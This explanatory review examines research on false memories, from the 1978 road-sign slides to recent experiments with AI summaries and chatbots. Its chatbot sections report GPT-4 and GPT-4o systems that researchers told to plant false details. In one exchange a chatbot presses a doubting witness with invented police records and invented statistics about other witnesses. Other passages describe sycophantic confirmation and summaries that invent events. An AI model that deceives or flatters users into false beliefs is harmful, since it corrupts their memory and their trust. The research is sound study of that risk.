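# How people take over false statements from AI-generated text and chatbot conversations

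## What does it mean to adopt a false statement, and how is it measured?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false, and people who read it sometimes repeat the false parts later. This is adoption: a person reports as true, or as remembered, a false statement that she met in a text or a conversation. Take a simple case. Someone watches a video in which a car stops at a yield sign. She then reads a summary of the video, and the summary has the car stopping at a stop sign. An hour later a researcher asks her which sign it was, and she answers that it was a stop sign. (Researchers have run something close to this with AI summaries.)

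Psychologists were studying how people adopt false statements decades before chatbots existed. They used slides, questionnaires and short stories. Experiments on AI text use similar designs, and their results can be misread in most of the same ways. In nearly all of this work, the experimenter inserts the false detail on purpose. Researchers can then count how many people adopt it, because they know exactly what is false and who has seen it.

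The woman's answer is a claim about what she saw. If she does recall a stop sign, she has a false memory, meaning that she reports having seen, heard or read something that was not there. People can also have false memories of texts, as when someone is sure that an article gave a figure it never gave.

A reader can remember a text correctly and still take a false belief about the world from it. For example, a character in a story might credit Benjamin Franklin with inventing the light bulb. If a reader is later asked who invented it and answers "Franklin", she is wrong about history, even though she may remember the story perfectly.

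People also miss some errors while reading but never repeat them. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although Noah took them. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes a study in which Duke undergraduates missed the error in 41% of such distorted questions. The researchers counted only students who could later show that they knew the right answer. A student who says "two" and an hour later names Noah as the builder of the ark accepted the false statement for a few seconds but did not adopt it.

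In practice these outcomes overlap. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that answering distorted questions can leave errors in what people know, even if they knew the right answer beforehand. A memory of a text can also turn into a belief about the world. In the experiment reported in *Fact learning*, people read stories that contained correct and misleading information, then labelled their answers on a knowledge test as things they remembered, just knew or found familiar. Two days later, information from the stories had shifted from "remembered" towards "just known", as people retained the claims but began to forget reading them.

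The experimenter's choice of question therefore matters a good deal, because the same person can answer "What did you see?" and "What is true?" differently on the same day.

### Slides, a question, a test

Modern research on false memories of events began in the early 1970s. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched films of car accidents and then estimated the speed of the cars. Those who heard that the cars "smashed" into each other gave higher speeds than those who heard "hit". A week later, they were also more likely to report broken glass, although there was none.

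This led to a standard design with three steps: an event, misleading information about it, and a test of memory for the event. The best-known example is *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978). In its first experiment, 195 students watched 30 colour slides, for about three seconds each, of a red Datsun turning a corner and knocking down a pedestrian. About half of the students saw the car stop at a stop sign, and the rest saw it stop at a yield sign. They all then answered 20 questions. Question 17 asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign or, in the other version, at the yield sign. For 100 students, the question named the wrong sign. The students then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated story before seeing pairs of slides, from which they had to pick the one they had seen before.

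When the question had named the right sign, 75% of students picked the right slide, compared with 41% when it had named the wrong one. This loss of accuracy, caused by false information received after the event, is called the misinformation effect. Guessing would have given 50%, so the misled students did worse than people with no memory of the sign would have, though the difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test.

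The gap of 34 points overstates the effect of the false detail because the comparison group had been reminded of the correct sign. The second experiment included a group whose question mentioned no sign. Of 30 people in each group, 21 chose correctly after a correct question, 19 after a neutral one and 13 after a misleading one. The false detail thus lowered accuracy by about 20 points compared with the neutral question. These groups were small, but false details also lowered accuracy in the fifth experiment, which used new slides and a set-up much closer to reading a summary. Participants read a description of the slides that contained errors and was supposedly written by someone who had had more time to look at them. Accuracy was 70.8% for details that the description left alone and 55.3% for those it got wrong.

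The timing of the misleading question also affected accuracy. In the third experiment, with 648 students, 46% of the misled students chose correctly when the question came straight after the slides, and 31.5% when it came just before the test. Students who got the question just before the test were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect in *The misinformation effect*. They repeated the third experiment online, using an accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls. A preprint that pools 480 studies from 1975 to 2025, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, puts the average effect at 0.735 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.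 The results vary widely, and about 92% of the variation between them is beyond what chance would produce. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular text will affect a particular reader, and the preprint suggests that the name "misinformation effect" may cover several related phenomena.

### Stories with errors in them

Researchers need a different set-up to study beliefs about the world, because there is no event to remember. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that contained information about the real world, some of it false. After a short delay, the readers took a general-knowledge test. Such a test need not refer to the stories. For example, people might have to name the largest ocean. The experimenter then counts how often they answer "Atlantic" if their story gave that answer, compared with people whose story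 did not name the largest ocean.

Readers used both true and false information from the stories to answer questions. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect. A week later, the effect was strongest for questions that readers had already answered in the first session, which suggests that giving a wrong answer once helps fix it in memory. Readers knew that they were drawing on the stories, but reading them also made readers more inclined to believe that they had known these "facts" before the experiment. This included wrong answers that people hardly ever gave without having read the stories.

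Prior knowledge seems to protect readers very little against adopting false statements. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, note that readers pick up story errors even when these contradict well-known facts. The most direct test is in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, where participants answered general-knowledge questions two weeks before they read the stories. They later repeated the stories' errors on questions they had answered correctly, even those they had answered with the highest confidence. The effect was just as large for facts they had known as for facts they had not.

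Given that result, the findings in this literature can't all be explained by errors filling gaps in what readers know. The result comes from research on fiction, where writers don't promise accuracy.

### Why would anyone do this?

Source monitoring means judging where a remembered detail came from. The woman in the example may be wrong only in attributing the words "stop sign" to the video when they came from the summary. In their 2025 review, Loftus and colleagues describe such mix-ups as common when people fill gaps in memory, and add that delay makes it harder to notice that the new information contradicts the event. This explanation fits the road signs well but the stories less well, since those readers knew where their answers came from and still adopted the errors. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) also argues that source monitoring alone cannot explain how people remember fiction.

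Fluency is how easily a text is read and understood, and readers can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The standard evidence is that people find repeated statements easier to process than new ones and rate them as truer, sometimes even when they know the statements are false. This account implies that a smoothly written falsehood is more likely to be believed than a clumsy one, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

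Knowledge neglect means failing to use what one already knows to reject a false claim while reading. The students who accepted that Moses took the animals onto the ark knew that it was Noah. When experimenters presented error-filled stories more slowly, readers reproduced more of the errors afterwards. They reproduced fewer when told to mark whether each sentence contained an error. Readers of stories apparently accept what they read unless they are repeatedly reminded to check.

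### Reading the numbers

Suppose that 36.4% of misled people give the false answer. That figure means little until one knows how many would have given it anyway. The control rate is the share of false answers among people who never met the planted error. In the experiment that supplies these figures, a chatbot interview with witnesses, it was 10.8%. There are two obvious ways to compare them:

- As a difference: 36.4 − 10.8 = 25.6 percentage points.
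- As a ratio: 36.4 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 3.4 times the control rate.

The ratio is more striking than the difference, but it misleads more easily. A rise from 0.1% to 0.34% is also a factor of 3.4, though it would affect hardly anyone. The difference shows that the planted errors produced about 26 extra false answers in every 100, but it doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 50% to 75.6% is the same 25.6 points, even though half the people in that test were already wrong. A third measure is the share of answers that exposure made false, out of those that would otherwise have been free of the error. This is 25.6 ÷ 89.2, or about 29%, assuming that exposure never steers anyone away from the false answer.

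Ratios and absolute figures can rank conditions differently even within one experiment. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a set of images, then showed some of them versions that AI had altered or animated. The main result was that videos made from altered images led to 2.05 times as many false memories as in the control group. Among the types of alteration, changes to people produced the most false memories in absolute terms, 45.3% of all memories reported in that condition, but changes to surroundings produced the highest ratio to the control group, at 2.2.

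None of these figures shows how the errors are distributed across people. A rate of 36.4% across many answers could mean that about a third of the people adopted every false statement, or that everyone adopted about a third of them. How well the control group remembers the event also matters. The fifty-year preprint found larger effects where controls were more accurate, which makes sense because people who have already forgotten the event have little accuracy to lose.

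A tendency to say "yes" can also distort the measurement. In a pilot for the 1978 experiments, Loftus and colleagues showed 129 people single slides and asked whether they had seen each one. After misleading information, people said "yes" 70% of the time to the sign they had not seen and 71% of the time to the sign they had seen. They could not tell the two apart, so the 70% alone would be misleading as a rate of false memory. Most people had said "yes" to whichever of the two slides came first. The experimenters could not interpret this cleanly, so they switched to showing slides in pairs, where people could not answer "yes".

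A test made up entirely of planted errors cannot distinguish people who have adopted the false details from people who agree with everything. It helps to add true details and false details that no text mentioned. People who habitually agree accept all of them, while misled people accept the true and planted details but reject the unmentioned false ones. A control group removes part of the bias, but only if both groups are equally inclined to agree. If the text or conversation itself makes people more agreeable, they say "yes" more often to everything, including the planted errors.

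### What happened to the old memory?

Even if the test is sound, the woman could still pick the stop sign for several reasons. The summary may have changed her memory of the yield sign, or it may have created a newer memory that keeps her from recalling the original. She may never have noticed the sign, in which case the summary filled the gap. Or she may remember the yield sign but give the answer she thinks the experimenter wants. The difference matters in practice because the right cue might bring back a blocked memory, but no cue will bring back one that was overwritten or never formed.

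Her wrong answer fits all of these. *Fate of memory* (1985), written in response to the critics McCloskey and Zaragoza, concedes that they may be right on this point. To see why, suppose that 100 people watch the slides and 40 of them notice the sign. With no misleading text, those 40 answer correctly and the other 60 guess. Half the guesses are right, which gives 70 correct answers. If everyone then reads a false description, the 40 still answer correctly. Of the 60 who never noticed the sign, 30 remember the description and go along with it, and 30 guess, 15 of them correctly. That gives 55 correct answers, a drop of 15 percentage points, although nobody has lost a memory. The drop in the fifth experiment of 1978 was almost exactly the same.

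McCloskey and Zaragoza removed the suggested item from the test. If the slides show a can of Coke and the text calls it 7-Up, the test offers Coke and Sunkist. Misled people who have lost their memory of the Coke should then do worse than controls. In later work with a test of this kind, misled people were as accurate as controls but slower to answer, whether they were right or wrong. The false detail interfered with their answering, but the original memory was apparently still usable.

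Loftus and colleagues had tried to rule out some of these possibilities in 1978. To find out whether people noticed the sign, they had 90 viewers fill in a diagram of the scene from memory. Overall, 45% put in the correct sign, and more than half did when the diagram drew their attention to the intersection. So many viewers had a memory that later information could interfere with. To check whether people were just going along with the questionnaire, the researchers explained the experiment after the test and asked them to state separately what they had seen and what the questionnaire had mentioned. Only two (12%) of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong sign said that they had seen one sign and read about the other. The researchers wrote that they could not tell from their data whether the new information alters the old memory or competes with it. Nobody can prove that the old memory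 was altered, because a memory that seems lost might still return with the right cue.

Nearly fifty years later, Wiechert and colleagues gave people four options instead of two and had them bet points on their answers, so they risked losing points if they just played along. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so compliance explains part of it. Then they reversed the order, presenting the misleading information before the original event. If people choose a false detail simply because it is more active in memory, they might be expected to choose it some of the time in that order too. The effect vanished, which favours overwriting or blocking as the explanation. Wiechert and colleagues warn that the reversed order may itself have produced the result, and the experiment does not separate overwriting from blocking.

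## Can a conversation with a chatbot create false memories?

A chatbot can react to what people type, unlike the questionnaire in the 1978 slide experiments, which mentioned the wrong road sign once, whatever the student answered. If a witness goes along with a false detail, the chatbot can tell her she is right and repeat it, and if she objects, it can tell her that the records disagree. Researchers at MIT and Elizabeth Loftus, who worked on the 1978 experiments, have run two experiments on how such conversations affect memory. In a third, much smaller experiment from Hong Kong, people wrote witness statements with the help of GPT-4.

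### A robbery and four kinds of interview

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery at a supermarket. It lasted two and a half minutes, and viewers could not pause it. The researchers had recruited them online and told them that the study was about what happens when people watch video coverage of a crime. After the video, the viewers rated their mood and played Pac-Man for a few minutes as a distraction. The researchers then assigned them at random to four groups of 50:

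- The control group answered no questions and went straight on to the memory test.
- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video on a web form. Five of the questions were misleading.
- The scripted chatbot group answered the same 25 questions in a chat window. The researchers told them that they were talking to an AI police chatbot, which did not react to their answers.
- The generative chatbot group got the same questions and the same story about a police chatbot, but here GPT-4 commented on their answers.

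Each misleading question presented a false detail as fact while asking about something else. One was whether a male customer resisted when the robber brandished a knife, though the video shows no such thing. The other false details were a car, a backpack for the cash, a brown hoodie and a tattoo.

After a second distraction, all 200 participants answered 25 follow-up questions on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of the questions asked about the planted errors, for example "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" The researchers counted any answer above 4 as a false memory, so a 5 counted the same as a 7. A week later, 194 participants took the same test again.

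| Group | False memories per person, out of five | Share of answers, same day | Share of answers, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 1.08 | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of answers, although Chan and colleagues sometimes write as if they were shares of people, for instance that the survey misled 21.6% of participants. The 36.4% for the generative chatbot is an average of 1.82 false answers out of five. The share of people who adopted at least one planted error from that chatbot must be a good deal higher. If only half of the group had done so, that half would have averaged 3.64 false answers each, and with everyone else at zero the standard deviation would have been at least 1.82. The actual standard deviation is 1.24, which rules out any share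 below about two-thirds. For the control group, the same arithmetic gives a share between 28% and 54%, so quite a few people falsely remember a car or a tattoo even when no survey or chatbot has misled them.

Most of the gap between the generative chatbot and the control group appeared without any language model. Misleading questions on a web form raised the rate of false memories by 10.8 percentage points, and the same questions from a scripted chatbot raised it by 16. GPT-4's replies came with a further 9.6 points, or roughly one extra false answer for every two people. The researchers found no reliable difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot, so there is no sign that a chat window and a police label do much by themselves. (Groups of 50 would often miss a difference smaller than about 12 points, though.)

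The figure of 9.6 points is the best available estimate of how much a chatbot's replies add to false memories, but it is also the least certain of the main results. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, which makes the result more credible. Their rank-based test gives P = 0.04, while a cruder t-test on the published averages gives about 0.06, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 20 points. The replies probably did increase false memories, but the true increase could be tiny or twice the estimate.

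The comparison with the control group is statistically much stronger, but the controls answered no questions before the test, while the other groups answered 20 ordinary questions along with the five misleading ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from questioning people about a video they half remember.

### How the chatbot handled doubt

One misleading question was whether the customer at the counter got down on the ground "when threatened by the robber with the tattoo". None of the robbers had a tattoo. Because the question is about the customer, a witness who concentrates on what the customer did can answer it without noticing that she has accepted that a robber had a tattoo. The question about the Datsun at the stop sign worked the same way.

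In an exchange that Chan and colleagues reproduce, the witness did notice the false detail, and typed that they weren't sure there was a robber with a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not "coincide with the records we have". It added that a tattoo might have been hard to spot in the situation, which gave the witness a reason for not remembering one, and that the detail was significant for understanding the crime. It then praised the witness's observation, which "though different, is still valuable", and claimed that only a small percentage of people had observed the tattoo. In the follow-up test, the witness reported seeing a tattoo on one of the robbers.

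The chatbot responded more warmly to witnesses who simply said "yes". Another question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. One participant answered "yes", but may have meant only the camera. The chatbot said the answer was correct, repeated the words about the car, speculated that the camera had filmed the robbers' vehicle, and called the witness's attention to detail "commendable". That made three mentions of the car, one in the question and two in the reply.

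The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to follow this routine and to assess each answer in no more than 60 words. If an answer matched either the truth or the planted error, the model was to use phrases such as "in line with the evidence". If it contradicted both, the model was to use phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". For variety, the researchers also added two instructions at random, one to stress the importance of details and one to confirm events at length, possibly with extra observations.

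Chan and colleagues name sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when the users are wrong, as a critical factor in their results. This describes the exchange about the car well enough, but not the one about the tattoo, in which the chatbot contradicted a witness who was right.

### Is it the AI or the feedback?

Psychologists knew about the effect of confirming feedback long before GPT-4 existed. In a 2001 experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, Zaragoza and her co-workers had interviewers press witnesses to make up answers about things that never happened. When the interviewers confirmed these answers, witnesses had more false memories of the invented events and more confidence in them, even though they had made up the details themselves.

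Repetition has a similar effect. Mitchell and Zaragoza found in 1996 that people were more likely to remember witnessing a suggested detail if they had encountered the suggestion several times. Varying the context between repetitions may strengthen this effect, because it makes it harder to tell where the detail came from. In the robbery experiment, the generative chatbot's replies repeated the planted errors in new sentences and new contexts.

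The generative chatbot therefore differed from the scripted one in several ways. It confirmed false answers, repeated the planted errors, added details to them, and cited police records and other witnesses. Any of these could account for the 9.6-point difference. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a scripted chatbot that prints "that is in line with the evidence" after each "yes", which takes a few lines of code, or a GPT-4 chatbot that replies neutrally. They tested neither, and they had no human interviewer. Their experiment supports the claims that misleading questions followed by confirming replies create more false memories than misleading questions alone, and that a language model will produce such replies on request. It doesn't show that the replies work better because an AI wrote them.

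It is also unclear whether all of the false answers were memories. The chatbot, in the role of the police, told the tattoo witness what the records contained, so if she trusted police records, she had good reason to believe in the tattoo even if she couldn't picture it. The follow-up question asked what people had *seen*, but they could still answer with what they had since learned. The misinformation effect shrank when Wiechert and colleagues made people bet points on their answers, a safeguard that Chan and colleagues did not include.

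A habit of agreeing could also inflate the false-memory counts. "Yes" was the wrong answer to all five questions about planted errors, and for the previous 10 to 20 minutes the chatbot had given approving replies to people who said "yes". Chan and colleagues do not report how often each group said "yes" to false details that nobody had suggested.

### Confidence, and one week later

Chan and colleagues also report that people's confidence in their false memories was about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control group. They measured confidence by subtracting 4 from the answer on the seven-point scale, so a false memory scores 1, 2 or 3. The averages were 0.48 for the control group, 0.84 for the survey, 0.81 for the scripted chatbot and 1.02 for the generative chatbot. The averages for the three groups that answered misleading questions were reliably higher than the control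 group's, but not reliably different from one another.

But averages below 1 are possible only if cases without any false memory were counted as zero. A group with more false memories then gets a higher confidence score, even if its members are no surer of them than anyone else. So the doubling in confidence partly reflects the higher number of false memories. Confidence in true memories was between 2.1 and 2.3 in every group, with no reliable differences.

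After a week, the false memory rate in the generative chatbot group had barely changed, from 36.4% to 36.8%. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others. This stability is less impressive given that the control rate almost doubled, reducing the difference between the two groups from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. That difference was still statistically reliable, but the generative chatbot group's differences from the survey and scripted chatbot groups no longer were (P = 0.15 and P = 0.10). The experiment therefore offers no firm evidence that the *replies* had a lasting effect on the number of false memories.

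The most likely reason the controls got worse is the first test, in which everyone had to say whether they saw a car, a knife and a tattoo. A week later, those things may have seemed familiar. The first test may also have affected the chatbot groups, but in a different way. Marsh and colleagues found that errors from stories were most persistent on questions people had already answered once, so some of the stability in the chatbot groups could come from people remembering their own earlier answers.

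The difference in confidence lasted better. After a week, average confidence was 1.12 in the generative chatbot group, significantly higher than in the control group (0.68) and the scripted chatbot group (0.79). The difference from the survey group just missed significance. The problem with the zeros also applies to these figures.

### Who was more susceptible?

Participants with less chatbot experience, more experience with AI in general, or more interest in crime investigations had more false memories on the first day. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who know AI but not chatbots may not know how chatbots go wrong, and that people interested in crime investigations process the suggestions more deeply.

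These explanations are guesses, and the findings are tentative too. The statistical model tested 17 coefficients, and the one for interest in crime (P = 0.012) would not remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The coefficients for experience with AI and experience with chatbots would, but these two measures surely overlap, and a model that includes overlapping measures can easily give them opposite signs. The model also has no term for which group people were in, so it can show who reported more false memories, but not whom the chatbot affected more than a survey would have.

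The researchers had predicted that age, gender and education would affect susceptibility to false memories, but none had a measurable effect. The paper still counts the prediction as confirmed because of the other three characteristics. People who rated the AI as more trustworthy were no more susceptible either, which counts slightly against the idea that the chatbot's authority caused the false memories.

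### Talking about an article

The second experiment had something that the robbery experiment lacked, an honest chatbot. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, wanted to know what a malicious chatbot could do by slipping false details into an otherwise accurate discussion. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 180 people online, with an average age of 35, and gave each of them one of three articles, on elections in Thailand, on drug development or on shoplifting in the UK. After a short distraction, they divided the readers into five groups of 36:

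- no further material
- an honest AI summary of the article
- a misleading AI summary, with false points among the true ones
- a discussion of the article with an honest chatbot
- a discussion with a misleading chatbot

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one in the robbery experiment, wrote the summaries and ran the discussions. Immediately afterwards, participants answered 15 questions about whether a particular point had appeared in the original article. Ten questions were about real key points and five were about false ones. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" and rated their confidence in each answer.

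The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories of any condition. People who had talked to it also recognised the fewest of the article's real points, and they were less confident about those points than people in the honest conditions. The misleading summary led to slightly more false memories than the honest conditions or no material, but according to Hedrih the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that the misleading summary "increased" false memories and that the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. Both accounts can be true if the average rose, but by too little to rule out chance.

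*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an unsigned blog post about the paper, reports a false-memory rate after the misleading chat that was 2.92 times the control rate. This figure needs some caution because the post doesn't give the control rate and, contrary to Hedrih's description, states that every participant read all three articles.

The post gives an example of the method. A participant discussing the article on shoplifting brought up regulation. The chatbot replied that there were rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for funding surveillance, and asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy. As with the robber's tattoo, the false detail is in the background and the question is about something else. Anyone who gives an opinion on privacy has accepted the rumour as a topic. The chatbot didn't claim here that the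 rumour was in the article, so participants who later said it was had made a source-monitoring error. This was an easy mistake because the whole conversation was about the article.

The results for the honest chatbot show that discussing an article with an AI doesn't give people many false memories unless the AI introduces errors. People who talked to the misleading chatbot accepted more false points and fewer true ones, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. If they had only become more inclined to say "yes", they would have accepted more of the true points too. The second experiment is more convincing on this point than the first.

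The experiments had different results for confidence. After the robbery interviews, confidence in true memories was the same in all groups. After the discussions of the article, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident of those who had used an AI. This may be because the police chatbot kept telling people that they were right, while the other one kept bringing up things that they could not remember reading.

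#### What can 36 people per group show?

With groups of this size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. That would be about 14 percentage points if the answers varied as much as they did in the robbery experiment. The preprint on fifty years of misinformation research reports an average effect of 0.735, so this experiment would probably have detected an average effect from a misleading summary. It would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect half that size.

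A misleading summary could therefore have given one reader in ten false memories without this experiment detecting an effect, so larger experiments are a better guide to the risk from AI summaries. The evidence that chat was worse than a summary is stronger, because the difference between the two was significant, but that difference is hard to interpret. A discussion may take longer than reading a summary, and it may repeat the false points more often or demand more attention. (Research on persuasion has the same problem when it compares conversations with static text.) The experiment also had only 12 people per article in each group, too few to show whether the effect depended on the article's subject.

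All participants took the test immediately, so it is unknown whether these false memories last a day. Hedrih points out that the articles had no personal relevance for the participants, who had no other source to check them against.

### Writing a witness statement with GPT-4

In both MIT experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbot to mislead people. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave no such instruction in *Tell Me What I Missed*. They showed 28 people a silent 36-second surveillance video of an apparent convenience store robbery. The video is confusing, with a person in a helmet coming in, people falling down and a bottle rolling across the floor. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote a witness statement with GPT-4, using it however they found helpful.

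Thirteen of them used unmodified GPT-4, and the other 15 used a version that followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. This guided version asked open questions about what the witness had already mentioned. If someone mentioned a vehicle, it would ask what colour the vehicle was rather than whether it was red. An hour after writing, everyone took a 50-question test on the video and answered questions about how they perceived the incident.

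The protocol made no difference to accuracy. The average score was 24.2 out of 50 in both groups. Guessing "yes" or "no" on every question would score about 25 on average, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference, unless people often chose the third option, "unsure". Users of ordinary GPT-4 judged the intruder more harshly, averaging 8.15 on a scale from 3 to 21, compared with 10.00 in the other group (P = 0.043). But Zhou and colleagues compared the groups on accuracy and four kinds of opinion, and with five independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result like this almost a quarter of the time.

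People who felt they had a clear picture of the incident also rated ordinary GPT-4 as more accurate, whereas in the guided group, people who felt they had a clear picture scored better on the test. This might mean that open questions help people judge their own memories. It might also mean very little, because correlations in groups of 13 and 15 people vary a lot by chance.

According to the interviews, participants spotted GPT-4's cruder inventions, such as sounds in a silent video, and one of them got the chatbot to remove the sound. But when the errors were plausible, such as the wrong number of people or the wrong colour of clothes, participants tended to blame their own memory. One suspected that the draft contained added details but was too unsure to correct them. Another, who had used the guided version, took the lack of correction as agreement, saying "it didn't say I was wrong after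 I said it". If people generally react like this, a chatbot's failure to correct them could have the same effect as confirming feedback.

These are remarks from a handful of people, and Zhou and colleagues didn't count how many of GPT-4's errors ended up in the statements or in later answers. They also tested nobody before the writing task and had no group that wrote without GPT-4, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot made memory better or worse. GPT-4 had little opportunity to affect some participants' memory. One wrote down everything first and used GPT-4 only to polish the language, and another pointed out that GPT-4 hadn't seen the video.

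### Would a human interviewer do any better?

The MIT Media Lab, where most of the researchers behind the two larger experiments work, presents those experiments on its website together with the study of AI-altered images, and concludes that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity" to distort human memory. None of the three studies compared the AI with a person doing the same job, which would be necessary to call the capacity unprecedented. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out a human interviewer because human interviewers vary in ways that are hard to control.

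A 2023 experiment with a social robot, which Chan and colleagues cite, comes closest to directly comparing machines with people as sources of false information. The robot gave people wrong information before a test of recognition memory, and 77% of the false words it supplied turned up as errors in their memories. Its influence was comparable to that of humans. But the experiment used isolated words rather than a complex event such as a crime, so it is only weak evidence that people treat false information from machines much as they treat it from each other.

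Human interviewers can be biased too. *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* describes John Baldwin's 1992 study of more than 600 police interviews with suspects in England and Wales, in which officers routinely started from assumptions and looked for confirmation. According to the article, police questions also shaped witnesses' accounts. A chatbot that confirms whatever fits the case file would do the same thing faster.

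No known experiment has had a generative chatbot and a human interviewer ask witnesses the same misleading questions and give the same feedback. There is also no known independent replication of either MIT experiment, and the lab still lists the robbery experiment as a preprint.

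## Do inaccurate AI summaries change what people remember?

In the 2025 comparison of summary and chat, the misleading summary had no clear effect on memory, but only 36 people read it. Two larger experiments have since tested reading without chat. In both, people who read an AI-written text with false details remembered an incident less accurately than people who read a correct version.

Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, of Georgetown University and the University of Washington, describe one of these experiments in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, a September 2026 preprint. They first checked how well ChatGPT and Google's Gemini summarise a short video of a car accident, then tested how one false detail in a ChatGPT summary affects people who have watched the video.

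### Twenty summaries of a car accident

According to the fullest press account, TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*, each model summarised two videos five times, for a total of 20 summaries. The videos are 25-second clips from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car arrives at an intersection, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again, and the driver walks over to him. The corner has a stop sign in one video and a yield sign in the other. The scene is modelled on the 1978 slides with the red Datsun.

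The models had fairly good instructions. According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, the prompt was neutral and factual, and asked for everything important in at least 300 words. The researchers compared each summary with a list of 19 central details. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of these, or almost ten. Nineteen of the 20 summaries omitted the collision, and 18 omitted what happened to the pedestrian afterwards. A few stated that there was no pedestrian.

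The two models left out about equally much, but they differed in what they got wrong:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central details left out, on average | 52.1% | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Summaries with invented content | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Summaries with a critical inaccuracy | 30% | 100% | 65% |

ChatGPT invented reckless manoeuvres, other vehicles and bystanders, while Gemini tended to get the direction of the turn or the order of events wrong. 90% of the summaries contained mistakes about minor details such as billboards. TecnoAndroid reports between seven and 21 errors per summary. Most of these are probably omissions, because the average summary left out almost ten central details.

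With only ten summaries per model, the difference in invented content (seven summaries against five) could easily be due to chance. The difference in critical inaccuracies (three against ten) is too large for that. But all 20 summaries describe nearly the same scene, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often these models would miss a collision in other footage. They also apply only to the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini tested, and OpenAI and Google replace their models every few months.

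### One changed sign

For the memory experiment, the researchers recruited 331 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of 328. Everyone watched the animation and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a 21-sentence summary by ChatGPT. The summary named the sign they had seen for about half of them and the wrong sign for the rest. It appeared one sentence per page, and readers had to stay on each page for at least a second. They then had to say which sign had been in the video, based on their memory of the video rather than the summary.

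Of those who had read the accurate summary, 83.6% named the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one. The difference is 38.8 percentage points, or between about 29 and 48 points after allowing for sampling error in groups of this size, so the summary almost certainly affected people's answers.

Clubic's *L'IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n'ont jamais existé* makes clear that the researchers, not ChatGPT, introduced this mistake by changing the sign. None of the errors that TecnoAndroid lists from the 20 summaries concerns a road sign. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a summary gets such a detail wrong, not how often summaries do.

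TecnoAndroid also writes that more than half of the sample ended up with an implanted false memory, which is too high. Only about half of the sample read the misleading summary, and 55.2% of that group named the wrong sign. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, since 16.4% of the people who read the accurate summary also named the wrong sign.

#### What does a gap of 39 points mean?

The question offered two signs, so anyone guessing had a 50% chance of being right. The misled group's 44.8% is close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference. This result could mean that many of them had lost a memory of the sign or that most of them never had one.

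To see how much the second explanation can account for, suppose that 28 out of 100 people remember the sign from the video. The other 72 never noticed it or have forgotten it by the next day. Of these, 39 go along with whatever the summary says, and 33 guess, half of them correctly.

- After an accurate summary, 28 + 39 + 16.5 = 83.5 people answer correctly.
- After a misleading summary, 28 + 16.5 = 44.5 people answer correctly.

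These are almost exactly the percentages in the experiment, although the summary has not changed anyone's memory of the sign. McCloskey and Zaragoza made this argument against the 1978 experiments, and it applies equally here. The 39 people who followed the misleading summary still adopted the error, because they were supposed to report what they saw and instead reported what they had read. But the numbers can be explained without assuming that the summary "rewrote" a memory, as several press accounts put it.

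The same example shows a problem with the comparison group. If these 100 people had read no summary, 28 would have remembered the sign and half of the other 72 would have guessed right, which makes 64 correct answers. The misleading summary lowers that number by 19.5, and the accurate summary raises it by the same amount. So half of the 39-point gap comes from the accurate summary helping people.

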